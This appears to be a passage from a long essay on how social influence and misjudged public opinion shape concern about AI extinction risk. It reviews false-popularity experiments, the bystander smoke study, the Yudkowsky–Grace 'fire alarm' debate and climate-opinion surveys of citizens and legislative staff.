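In his example, only 15% of people would choose option A over option B if left to themselves, but by accident 95% of the first choosers picked A. Newcomers who split the difference between their own preferences and the crowd's choose A 55% of the time. That lowers the displayed share, so the next group chooses A even less often. The displayed share, s, stops falling only when newcomers choose A at that same rate, which means s = (15 + s)/2. The solution is s = 15, the percentage who would have chosen A with no information about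 one another.

This conclusion holds even if people care much more about the crowd, as long as they give some weight to their own judgement, but the correction is far slower. If w is the weight people put on the crowd and n is the total number of choices so far, the gap between the displayed share and 15% shrinks in proportion to n^−(1 − w). Suppose the display starts with 100 choices, 95 of them for A. A loses its majority after about 420 more people have chosen if w is 0.5, but only after nearly 390,000 if w is 0.9. A false impression that is certain to fade eventually could still outlast any debate in which it matters.

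Correction was fairly quick in the experiments that van de Rijt reviewed. In 15 of the 16 worlds in the first music markets, the ranking moved closer to the independent ranking from the first half of the downloads to the second. He found the same pattern in Solomon Asch's conformity studies from the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. People gave the wrong answer 37% of the time when the others were unanimous, but only 9% of the time when a single person had given the right answer.

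Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment of his own with 5,068 people, who chose between pairs of things such as wallpapers, songs, film stars running for president and ideas for helping the environment. In each of seven pairs, he gave the less popular option a fake lead of about 93% to 7%. The first 100 people chose that option only about half the time, and by the end, in every pair, most people had chosen the other one.

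In another version, he controlled which options people could see. Each participant saw only what two earlier participants had chosen, and if both had chosen the same thing, the computer recorded that choice automatically. The worse option then kept its lead in two of the seven cases, the election and the environmental ideas. Most people in this version had no chance to choose the better option because so few earlier participants had picked it. This is closer to the position of a legislator whose colleagues never mention extinction, because she may not come across the argument at all, even with a low score at the bottom of a list.

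### Random favours to projects, petitions and comments

People have little at stake when they choose between wallpapers for a researcher, so van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, gave random help to people who were already looking for support on real websites. Random support isn't quite the same as false popularity, since a donation is real money, but it is unrelated to merit. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, they donated to 100 of 200 new, unfunded projects. Of the projects they helped, 70% later attracted a donation from someone else, compared with 39% of the others.

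Additional early donations added little to the effect of the first. Healy (2014), in *Success breeds success up to a point*, quotes a second Kickstarter experiment in which 32% of projects with no initial donation attracted further funding, compared with 74% of those that got one donation and 87% of those that got four. The difference between one and four donations was small enough to be chance. According to van de Rijt's later paper, the early donations attracted further funding but did not noticeably change how many projects reached their funding goals.

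The effect was weakest for petitions, which are closer to politics. The researchers added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions on the website Change.org. Over the next two weeks, those petitions gained an average of 2.32 further signatures and the others gained 1.74, a difference that could have been chance. In *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016) tried again with 400 petitions of their own, all calling for higher taxes to reduce inequality. Each petition started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from a pool of 60 volunteers who really supported its cause.

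One person signed 321 of the 400 petitions, so the most useful figures leave out people who signed more than one. Petitions that began with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 more, and those that began with 59 gained 0.81. Extra initial signatures did attract more signers, but only about one for every 150 added. The researchers point out that the signers were strangers and that the experiment excluded growth through the website's list of popular petitions or through signers telling their friends. An open letter about AI risk has both of these advantages if its signers are famous, so the experiment is better evidence about adding unknown names to a letter than about adding a Nobel laureate's.

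Early approval and early disapproval may not work in the same way. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment on a news-discussion site where readers could vote comments up or down. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. A fake positive vote made further positive votes 32% more likely. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) explains that it raised a comment's final score by 25%, while a fake negative vote had no lasting effect overall. Some readers followed the negative vote, but others corrected it, which cancelled out the effect.

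If politicians behaved like those readers, one jeer at a colleague's speech about extinction would have a smaller lasting effect than one show of support. But politicians may well behave differently, because one who defends a ridiculed colleague could be ridiculed too, whereas a reader who supports an unfairly treated comment risks nothing. The effect on the website also varied by topic and by whether readers saw the opinions of friends or enemies, so it could easily be different in a legislature.

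### A committed minority

All these experiments gave people something to judge for themselves. With some conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, neither option is better in itself, but it is much better to do what everyone else does. False popularity should be harder to correct in such cases, because nobody gains by switching alone.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, created conventions of this kind from scratch. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members paired off at random, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices, but every group quickly settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates who always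 used the same alternative name, whatever anyone else did.

In the five groups where confederates made up at most 21% of the total, the old name survived, and on average only 6% of the ordinary members were using the new one at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most ordinary members switched. One matched pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name won only in the group with the extra one.

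The researchers' model suggests how a quarter of a group can get the other three quarters to switch to a new name. In the model, people remember about their last 12 encounters and use the name that would have matched the most partners. If 25% of a group uses the new name, an ordinary member has about a 1 in 70 chance of having met it in more than half of her last 12 encounters. At 15%, the chance is only about 1 in 1,500. Each person who switches makes the new name slightly more common for everyone else, so above a certain point the switching sustains itself. People with longer memories are less likely to meet the new name that often by chance, so the model predicts that it takes a larger minority to get them to switch.

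Centola and colleagues say they don't expect the 25% threshold to be universal, so campaigners should not treat it as a target. The confederates in their experiment never gave up, met everyone in the group equally often and faced no punishment beyond a small loss of pay. Legislators who talk about extinction may mostly meet one another, and some will stop if it goes badly. Ordinary participants also had no attachment to the name they gave up. When the researchers simulated people biased towards the established name, the minority had to be only slightly larger, but a name for a face is still a poor proxy for an opinion a politician has defended in public.

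### What teachers expect of their pupils

The best-known research on self-fulfilling prophecies comes from schools, where a teacher with a false belief about a child has authority over the child and most of a year to act on it. In the original experiment in the 1960s, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and his colleague Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, whom they had actually picked at random, were about to make rapid progress. They reported that those pupils then gained more on an intelligence test than the others did.

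Later results were much weaker. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021) reports that Rosenthal soon tried to repeat the experiment at another school and found no benefit. It also cites a count by Jussim and Harber in which only slightly over a third of the replications found an effect. *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Jussim and Harber, 2005), a review of 35 years of research, concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur in classrooms but are usually small and may be more likely to fade than to build up. It put the typical effect at a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2, which means that false expectations would account for 1% to 4% of the variation in pupils' results. Some other reviewers have estimated smaller effects, and others much larger ones.

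Teachers' expectations still predict how pupils will do, but Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, attributes this mostly to accuracy. A teacher who expects a child to struggle with fractions has usually seen the child struggle with them. The same explanation may apply when a political adviser predicts that nobody in a legislature will sign a statement about extinction and nobody does. The prediction could have discouraged legislators from signing, but the adviser may just know them well. To find out, someone would have to change the adviser's expectation without changing the legislators, as Rosenthal tried to do with teachers' expectations of their pupils.

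Education Next's *The Power of Teacher Expectations* argues for stronger effects. Pupils may lower their own ambitions to match a teacher's, and teachers may give less time to children they expect to do badly, which moves results towards the teacher's expectations. Jussim and Harber accept that some effects are large and think powerful ones may occur selectively among pupils from stigmatized groups. Small average effects therefore don't rule out serious harm to the people who are easiest to dismiss.

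### From songs to a policy issue

When false popularity faded in these experiments, people moved back towards what they would have chosen alone, which is not necessarily the truth. In the music markets, "quality" meant only what independent listeners liked. A false impression of how much legislators worry about AI risk should likewise be fragile, whether it understates or overstates their private concern. Its fading would not show whether AI is dangerous. A campaign that made mostly unconcerned legislators seem widely alarmed would gain little from that impression for long.

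People could also check a song for themselves in a few minutes. They can't check whether AI will cause human extinction that way, and a conclusive demonstration would come too late. Trying today's AI systems and reading about their failures gives people some evidence about the future, but informed people disagree about what that evidence implies. A legislator who can't judge the matter herself has good reason to rely more on other people's apparent opinions. In the arithmetic of shrinking leads, that extra reliance makes a false impression last much longer. Experience should therefore correct false impressions more slowly for AI risk than for songs, and most slowly for the parts of the argument about systems nobody has built yet.

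Forming an opinion about AI risk is also a different kind of choice from voicing it. Deciding whether the danger is real is like judging a song, since the answer doesn't depend on how many people accept it. Deciding whether to mention it at a hearing is more like choosing a name for the face, because a speaker is better off if others mention it too. Van de Rijt says his optimism does not extend to situations like the second, and he expects inferior choices to persist where people's payoffs depend heavily on one another (as in a bank run), where groups punish deviance, or where the media mostly cover whatever is already popular. All three conditions could affect what people say publicly about AI risk. Public silence could therefore persist and then break suddenly, as in Kuran's model, even if private opinions follow the evidence.

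The songs at the extremes give some support to the rival explanation, that attention follows evidence. The very best songs recovered even when the chart was upside down, and overwhelming evidence about AI would probably also attract attention. Other people's choices mattered most for songs of middling quality. Beliefs about what others think should likewise most influence attention to AI risk when the evidence is serious enough to worry people but leaves room for reasonable doubt.

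## The smoke-filled room and the dispute over a fire alarm for AI

In the 1960s the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley used white smoke from a wall vent to study how the presence of other people changes someone's response to a possible emergency. The smoke was worrying but ambiguous, because it might have been steam. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, based an argument about AI on their results, and people have debated since then whether the comparison holds.

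### Three people and a vent

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) piped smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke, and the rest were in groups of three real participants.

Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with the two actors. If three people each have a 75% chance of reporting the smoke and ignore one another, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.25³, or just over 98%. But someone reported it in only three of the eight groups without actors. Of the 24 people in those groups, one reported it in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant, and only three ever did.

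The groups of real participants are more revealing than the ones with actors, because nobody in them knew anything that the others didn't. Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, points out that deferring to the actors isn't very strange, since a person whose two companions look calm has some reason to think they know something.

The students' own explanations don't mention embarrassment. According to the passages of the paper that Grace quotes, those who stayed said they had decided it wasn't a fire. They suggested steam, vapour from the air conditioning, or smog meant to simulate a city. Two students, from different groups, thought it was a gas to make them answer the questionnaire truthfully, and weren't bothered by it. Almost all said they had paid little or no attention to the others in the room.

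Latané and Darley concluded that other people's calm had changed how the students interpreted the smoke. The students may instead have been afraid of looking scared, and talked themselves into a harmless explanation without noticing why. This difference matters for AI risk because an anonymous survey could reveal fear that a legislator hides, but it would find none in a legislator whose colleagues' calm has persuaded her that there is nothing to fear.

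An earlier experiment by the same pair is harder to explain by embarrassment. Participants heard someone in another room having what sounded like a seizure. Those who thought they were the only listener responded more than three times as fast as those who thought four others could also hear it, although none of the supposed listeners could see what anyone else did. The usual explanation is that each person felt less responsible when others could help. That explanation is closer to the free-riding problem than to fear of ridicule, and a legislator who assumes that a better-qualified colleague will bring up the risk of extinction is in much the same position.

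### Fights, cardiac arrests and other emergencies

Psychologists have replicated the general finding many times with other emergencies. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, much less than in the smoke-filled room. The effect was weaker when the situation was clearly dangerous, when the bystanders knew each other, and when they were ordinary participants rather than actors told to do nothing.

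Repeats of the smoke experiment itself are harder to find. Grace describes a filmed one by the psychologist Dominic Abrams. He told her that it was a genuine experiment and that, as he remembered it, people always reacted more slowly when they were with other people. But he never wrote it up.

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 real public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help a victim in 91% of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of this by about 10%. At an average conflict, fewer than four of about 16 bystanders intervened, so most individuals still did nothing. These findings are compatible with the laboratory work because a larger crowd can make each person less likely to act and still make it more likely that someone does.

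What happens after the first person acts matters more for AI risk than for a fight, because one volunteer may be enough to stop a fight but passing a law takes more than one legislator. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* notes that researchers have seldom studied how bystanders coordinate in real emergencies.

AI risk also resembles the smoke more than the fight, since people disagree about whether there is any danger. *Bystanders’ willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* reports that people were less willing to help when they could see someone more competent nearby. Most politicians are in a similar position, since they can see many people who know more about AI than they do. If those experts seem relaxed or say nothing in public, a politician may wait for them to act, even without any fear of embarrassment.

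### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky thought many AI researchers were following an unstated plan. They agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be dangerous some day, but it seemed far off, so they would wait to work on the danger until some event showed that AGI was near. He argued that no such event would come in time.

Yudkowsky's first premise is that people suppress their fear to avoid looking foolish, and mistake this reluctance for doubt about the danger. He supports it with his experience of real fire alarms. He couldn't recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that there was a fire, so he considers an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. If people stayed seated in a smoky room because they doubted there was a fire, they should hesitate even more when an alarm sounds. But in his experience, people leave when they hear an alarm.

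The second premise explains the puzzle, because an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone who hears it knows that the others have heard it too and that nobody will lose face by going outside. An alarm can do this even if it isn't good evidence of a fire, just as people in Morris and Shin's model give a public signal more weight than its accuracy justifies.

According to the third premise, no development in AI short of AGI will have this effect. Yudkowsky gives several reasons, starting with the record of inventors. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. If the people closest to a breakthrough can't foresee it, those further away are unlikely to.

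Yudkowsky also thinks that sceptics can always explain an achievement away, sometimes correctly. The first impressive tasks that machines master tend to be ones that people had wrongly thought were hard. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned more about chess than about progress towards AGI. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, more seriously because its methods were more general, but anyone could still argue that Go had turned out to be easy. Researchers would not get a warning from their daily work either. Laboratories pay their best people to work on whatever is still difficult, so AI always feels difficult to them.

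Yudkowsky doubted that confident predictions of a distant AGI had much basis. At one conference, after a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was far away, he asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was that AI wouldn't reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50% to 60%, and the researcher was confident in the prediction. Within months a new method scored about 70%, which didn't disprove the prediction but made it look less certain.

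Yudkowsky's survey evidence is less convincing. Researchers who were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance of this within 121 years, while those asked the same about every *task* gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky attributed the gap to the researchers' sense of which answer was socially desirable. But the group asked about occupations had already given dates for several particular ones, including one they expected to be automated especially late, so they may just have been trying to be consistent.

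Yudkowsky concludes from these premises that anyone waiting for concern to become respectable will wait until it is too late to help much. He offers a test for people who say they are merely uncertain. They first imagine believing that there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, then imagine that everyone else believes this too and agrees on what to do about it. If acting feels very different in the second case, he says, uncertainty about the date was not the reason they hesitated.

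The test shows that other people's beliefs matter, but not that embarrassment is the reason. In Yudkowsky's second case, action is also much more likely to work, since everyone else would be joining in. The silent legislators in the hearing example would speak up in that case even if part of what they stood to lose was time and political favours rather than dignity.

### Grace's reply

Grace agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. She is agnostic about whether AGI will have a fire alarm, and she tentatively accepts that people are less cautious when others are watching. She mainly disagrees that people need an alarm to escape a danger. She thinks being watched slows the growth of concern but doesn't stop it.

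She begins with real alarms, which people often ignore. In Abrams's film, volunteers who were with actors stayed in the room even though smoke was coming in and a smoke alarm was ringing. In another filmed experiment, people who heard only a fire alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do, then left quickly when a person in a vest told them to go. Ten people died in the restaurant of a Woolworths shop in Manchester in 1979, and accounts of the fire describe diners who wanted to finish their meals although they could see smoke and hear the alarm. Grace isn't sure how well supported this explanation of the deaths is.

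Fire researchers knew long before this dispute that people ignore fire alarms. Proulx (2000) is a bulletin titled *Why Building Occupants Ignore Fire Alarms*. *Pedestrian behavior during evacuation from road tunnel in smoke condition* describes an experiment in a road tunnel in which bus passengers stayed in their seats as smoke surrounded them and then as a siren sounded. The first nine got up only after a recorded voice told everyone to leave their vehicles and go to the nearest exit. The passengers knew they were taking part in an evacuation experiment, though, so they may have been waiting for instructions.

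Grace also thinks common knowledge is a poor explanation for why some alarms work, because it isn't clear what the alarm makes common knowledge. It can't be that there is a fire, because there usually isn't one. It is unlikely to be that there is some small probability of a fire, because hardly anybody knows what that probability is. And if people sometimes ignore alarms, it can't be that leaving is acceptable, because someone who hears an alarm can't be sure that everybody else thinks so.

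This last point is right about the strict definition, but it is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's practical claim. In the hearing example, a legislator had reason to speak if the chance that enough colleagues would join her was above 40%, so she doesn't need to be certain of them, let alone certain that they are certain of her. An alarm that people obey more often than not could be good enough. But if certainty is unnecessary, a good survey or a frank colleague can do part of what an alarm does, which is most of what Grace wanted to establish.

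Grace guesses that fire alarms work in several ways. They wake people who are asleep, make a noise horrible enough to be worth escaping even if there is no fire, and give a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgement. She says her housemates would think her reasonable if she looked for a fire because an alarm was ringing, but a little foolish if she looked because she thought she smelled smoke.

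In dormitories and schools, people leave when a fire alarm sounds because someone in authority has decided that they must. That person made the rule in advance and from a distance, when making it didn't make them look frightened. An AI company could likewise decide early what test result would stop a project, and give a particular person the power to stop it. Grace argues more broadly that fire alarms are things people build. Yudkowsky was looking for one among the achievements of AI systems, where she agrees it would be hard to find.

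Grace isn't even convinced that the shame is about fear. She lists other things she would find hard to do in front of a silent group, such as wearing a cape, dancing first, or leaving because hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window. None of them would make her look scared. One alternative she offers is that walking out is a bid for the others to follow, and it is humiliating if they don't.

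Grace proposes a way to test whether people stay in the room because they fear looking frightened or because leaving implies a bid to lead the others. Suppose someone says, "I'm just going to go outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person." Saying this should make leaving harder if the obstacle is fear of looking frightened, but easier if it is the implied bid for leadership, because the speaker has told the others that they needn't come. Grace's intuition is that it would make leaving easier, but nobody seems to have run the experiment. A political version would compare legislators who may voice a personal worry about extinction with legislators who must ask their colleagues to sign something.

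### How worry spread about DNA and the ozone layer

Instead of alarms, Grace describes a conversation in which people test each other's level of concern. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and says it could be smoke, and a third goes to look. If the others are worried, each remark can be a little more serious than the last.

One of Grace's examples is less reassuring than she intends. She was standing in a square in a foreign city with colleagues when they heard a very loud bang. They joked about bombs and changed the subject. Grace stayed worried, secretly looked it up on her phone and messaged a friend. She interprets the jokes as a quick round of testing, in which the more concerned people became less so. But the group calmed down without learning anything about the bang, and Grace, its most worried member, hid her opinion from the others.

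Her historical examples are on a larger scale. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and a few people began to worry about what certain experiments might produce. As Grace understands it, concern grew despite opposition from other scientists that lasted until the end, and led to the 1975 Asilomar conference, which drew up safety rules. No accident had prompted this. The case fits her account well, but it also includes something like a deliberately built fire alarm. In 1974 a group of prominent biologists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on some of the experiments, and every researcher in the field could know that the others had seen it.

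In the ozone case, the worry was that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the layer of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. Grace's nearest candidate for an alarm is a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which found strong scientific support for this hypothesis and seems to have prompted several countries to ban CFCs. She compares it to one person smelling smoke, going to look, and coming back to tell friends, who then worry too. Evidence played a large part, and a national academy's report has the advantage she sees in real alarms, because officials can cite it without relying on their own judgement.

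Grace doesn't claim to be an expert on either case, and says her account of the ozone layer comes from a quick look at Wikipedia. Both problems were easier than AI risk in some respects. The biologists belonged to a fairly small profession and could pause their own work, and manufacturers could find substitutes for CFCs in spray cans. Two successes chosen from memory can show that societies sometimes act early without an alarm, but they can't show how often this happens.

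### COVID-19 as a counterexample

One can accept everything Grace says about the rarity of alarms and draw the opposite lesson. Creating common knowledge takes effort, so most dangers arrive without an alarm, and the lack of one may be why societies respond late. On this view, the gradual process she describes exists but is too slow. The usual example is COVID-19, which spread around the world in early 2020 while governments and citizens were still working out how worried it was acceptable to be. Other examples are the Chernobyl and Challenger disasters and the slow response to climate change.

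Grace's own description of the pandemic gives this argument some support. She recalls waves of concern, huge differences between individuals, and people judging one another harshly for too much caution or too little. She doubts there was ever near-universal agreement on anything. Because cases of the virus could double within days, a process like that wasted time that could not be recovered. AI risk might be similar if the dangerous period is short.

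But COVID-19 did have an alarm, which people had built and given to a recognized authority. The World Health Organization declared an international public health emergency, its highest level of alert at the time, on 30 January 2020, yet many Western governments imposed serious restrictions only in March. A defender of the argument could say that the declaration wasn't a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense because it never made drastic action socially acceptable. That may be true, but if a warning counts as an alarm only when people act on it, the theory can't be proved wrong.

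The pandemic is therefore better evidence that responses come late than it is for any one cause of the delay. Restrictions were extremely expensive, early data were poor, and some officials sincerely expected a milder disease. The same is true of the other disasters. An engineer may keep quiet about a fault because she fears for her job, and a country may keep burning coal because it is cheap, without either misjudging what others believe.

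### Predictions that can be checked by late 2026

Yudkowsky's clearest prediction is that AI developments won't produce agreement. He imagined that in the last years before AGI, sceptics would still be pointing out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, yet Republicans in Washington were still scoffing at apocalyptic warnings in September 2026, which bears out his prediction. He was less accurate in predicting that the heads of major AI research groups would keep publicly mocking fears of extinction, since three of them signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023.

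He also expected any general panic to be based on terrible reasoning, to bear no relation to how close AGI was, and perhaps to start with a Hollywood film. We can test this by looking at what came just before each surge of attention. If the surges follow real advances in AI or informed warnings about it, he was too pessimistic about the public, though he could still be right that none of them settles the argument.

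Grace expects people who speak out to matter more than AI milestones. She suggests that Stephen Hawking's warning about AI was arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because he took responsibility for the judgement and others could follow him. If so, attention should jump after a respected person speaks out, even in a month without new AI advances. Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 may be one such alarm. Grace's account also implies that each early speaker should make it easier for the next to speak out, so later speakers should include people who are more cautious and have more to lose.

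Grace also expects sides to form. Once enough people share a worry, they begin to get more approval from one another than mockery from everyone else, and the worry can become a sign of political loyalty, as it did with climate change. For AI risk, the parties would increasingly differ in what their members say about extinction. This would make it easier to voice the worry on one side and harder on the other, and Grace suspects it would also make it harder for everyone to agree eventually.

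The two accounts overlap a good deal. Both allow for a long period of argument in which concern rises unevenly. In Grace's account, the conversation can move towards calm as easily as towards alarm, so a retreat like the one at the Paris summit in 2025 doesn't refute it. If an AI development led most governments and leading researchers to agree on the danger while there were still years left to act, that would count heavily against Yudkowsky's account. It would count heavily against Grace's if respected people kept speaking out and the evidence kept getting stronger, but their colleagues were still no more willing to join them.

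## Measured errors about what others believe, from climate policy to AI

Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about what happens when people hide their worry from one another, but neither measured how badly people misjudge their group's views. Measuring this requires asking people both what they think and what they guess others think. Researchers have asked both questions mostly about climate policy, while surveys about AI nearly always ask only the first. Climate research is therefore the best available guide to how large these errors are, who makes them and whether correcting them changes anything.

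### A majority that thinks it is a minority

In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 American adults to estimate what percentage of Americans worried about climate change and what percentage supported each of four policies to limit it. They compared the guesses with national polls by a Yale research programme, which had used the same survey company and policy descriptions in the same year. About 66% of Americans were worried, but the average guess was 43%. Support for the policies ranged from 66% to 80%, while the average guesses ranged from 37% to 43%.

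On each question, between 79% and 88% of participants guessed too low. Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats', but Democrats also guessed too low, and both parties' estimates for the whole country roughly matched Republicans' actual opinions. Participants were no more accurate about their own state than about the nation.

The Americans in this survey were wrong about which side was larger, which is worse than only misjudging the size of the majority. If 70% of people agree with a legislator and she thinks 55% do, she still knows that she is in the majority. If she thinks only 38% do, she expects to be speaking for a minority.

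Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025) found smaller errors in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, a survey of 3,653 adults in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how many of their fellow citizens think humans are at least partly causing climate change, by amounts ranging from 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil. But the true figures were 71% in Indonesia and 88% in Brazil, so people in both countries still guessed, on average, that about two thirds held this view, and were right that it was the majority.

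Elites make similar errors. Mildenberger and Tingley (2017), in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs*, used six surveys of the public in the US and China and of US political and intellectual elites. In every group, people tended to overestimate how close others' views were to their own. Most also underestimated support for climate action, whatever their own views.

Sparkman and colleagues looked for the causes of the American error. People guessed lower if they lived in more conservative places or followed conservative news, although the researchers call this evidence preliminary. They also say that impressions of public opinion can be decades out of date, especially when opinion has changed but the law has not. Gavrilets and colleagues' simulations produced a similar delay without anyone lying.

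The same simulations predicted that pluralistic ignorance would peak higher in loose cultures than in tight ones. Geiger and colleagues checked this with existing data from 55 countries on whether people would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. People in looser cultures misjudged one another's willingness slightly more. That fits the prediction, but data from one point in time can't show whether the error also fades sooner in those cultures.

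### How a survey can create a gap

People guess what others think partly by consulting their own opinion. Psychologists call this projection, and they call the resulting error the false consensus effect. Projection can explain why Republicans, who are less likely to support climate policies, guessed lower than Democrats. But it can't explain why the average American guessed so low, because projection pushes the average guess up when most people support a policy. For example, if 70% of people support a policy, and supporters guess that 60% of the country supports it while opponents guess 40%, the average guess is 54%.

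People also tend to underestimate large percentages and overestimate small ones. Geiger and colleagues mention this habit, and it fits their results well. A person who moved every true figure halfway towards 50% would guess 60.5% for Indonesia and 69% for Brazil. The average guesses were actually about 63.5% and 67%. Much of the error in those countries could come from how people handle percentages, rather than from silence or fear of ridicule. In the United States, however, the same habit would turn 66% support into a guess of 58%, still far above what Americans guessed.

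The American guesses were also crude. Many people answered 50% or 25%, and the average guesses for the most and least popular policies differed by only about 6 points, although real support differed by 14. Participants seem to have applied one general impression of how Americans feel about climate action to each policy.

Question wording can also produce a gap. For *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*, Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues asked Germans in 2021 to guess how many of their fellow citizens thought human activity was the primary cause of global warming. The median guess was about 68%, close to the 65% who agreed with the statement when part of the same sample was asked. But in an earlier poll, 90% of Germans had said that human activity *contributes* to global warming. Compared with that poll, the same guess would look like an underestimate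 of 22 points.

On most of the five subjects in the survey, Germans slightly overestimated agreement with the climate-friendly position. They guessed, for example, that 33% of people wanted to ban sales of new petrol and diesel cars by 2030, when 28% did. Individual guesses were typically off by 14 to 20 points, but some were too high and others too low, so the errors aren't pluralistic ignorance.

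Sparkman and colleagues avoided the wording problem by reusing the pollsters' descriptions of the policies. The error they found in the United States therefore looks real as well as large, while the smaller errors found elsewhere are more doubtful. Applying the American result to AI requires explaining why AI would resemble climate change in the United States rather than in Germany.

### What politicians and their staff think voters want

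Members of Congress learn about their voters partly from their senior staff. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed 101 of these staffers in August 2016, most of them chiefs of staff or legislative directors. They asked the staffers what constituents thought about gun control, limits on carbon pollution, repeal of the Affordable Care Act, infrastructure spending and a higher minimum wage. On all five issues, staffers misjudged opinion in their own district or state, often thinking it was more conservative than it was. Yet 80% said that constituents' opinions were very or extremely important to the advice they gave.

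Competitive elections didn't seem to make staffers more accurate. Staffers whose own opinions differed from their constituents' made larger errors, as did those who had more contact with businesses and conservative groups than with liberal and citizens' groups. In an experiment within the survey, staffers were more likely to treat a message as representative of their constituents if it came from a business than if it came from ordinary constituents. If AI companies contact an office more often than worried voters do, its staff could underestimate those voters' worry in the same way.

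Fewer than one in ten of the staffers contacted took part, and Democratic offices were overrepresented. But one of the study's methods, the list experiment, could also be used to estimate how many legislators privately fear extinction from AI, without identifying any of them. In a list experiment, each person sees several statements and reports how many are true, but not which ones. A random half of the group also sees a sensitive statement, and the difference between the two halves' averages shows roughly what share of people it applies to. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues used this method to estimate that about 45% of staffers had changed their opinion of a bill after a group donated to their boss's campaign.

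Furnas and LaPira (2024) found that other unelected people with political influence also misjudge public opinion, and that they seem to infer it from their own preferences.

A recent Norwegian survey asked 1,739 citizens, 794 local politicians and 1,192 civil servants in central government about serving no meat in canteens one day a week to reduce emissions. Some people in each group gave their own opinion, and others said whether they thought most Norwegians agreed with the idea. About 52% of citizens agreed, but 61% of citizens, 74% of local politicians and 55% of civil servants thought that most Norwegians were against it.

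The civil servants were therefore slightly more accurate than the public, and were less accurate only when the researchers compared them with citizens of similar background, ideology and party. Local politicians did worse in both comparisons. The question was hard, however, because opinion was almost evenly divided, so someone who believed support was 49% would have given the wrong answer. Walgrave and Soontjens (2025) provide better evidence that the problem is general, since they found that local politicians in Flanders underestimated public support across six climate issues.

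These studies cast doubt on politicians' sense of what is popular, which is central to the Mackinac Center's account of the Overton window. But the errors they document are about voters, and a staffer who misjudges the district's views may still know exactly what colleagues think.

### Whether correcting the error changes anything

Barnfield and colleagues, drawing on work by Dale Miller and Deborah Prentice, suggest that learning that most people agree with you might free you to voice an opinion you already had. It might also persuade you that enough others will act to make acting worthwhile, or make you more confident that the opinion is correct. Greater confidence would fit the rival explanation better than the claim about AI risk.

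In an experiment, Mildenberger and Tingley corrected Americans' beliefs about Chinese opinion by telling them that 98% of Chinese people believe global warming is happening. These Americans became more supportive of a climate agreement between the two countries. This could well be because they now expected China to cooperate. An agreement with China benefits Americans more if the Chinese public takes the problem seriously, and the same could be true of an agreement to slow AI development.

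Another positive result bears more directly on who speaks up. In an experiment by Geiger and Swim (2016), described by Barnfield and colleagues, American psychology students were more willing to discuss climate change after the researchers led them to believe that their peers shared their views. But several experiments of this kind, including this one, used invented figures. Geiger and colleagues warn that these may make public opinion look more favorable than it is and so exaggerate what a true correction could achieve.

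In their own experiment, Geiger and colleagues gave people real polling figures for their country. Among people who already believed in climate change, the figures did little to increase willingness to change their lifestyles or support for government action. These people became very slightly more willing to express their opinion, but the true effect could easily have been zero. This is discouraging for the claim about AI risk, because if fear of disagreement keeps people quiet, correcting their beliefs about others' views should make them more willing to speak.

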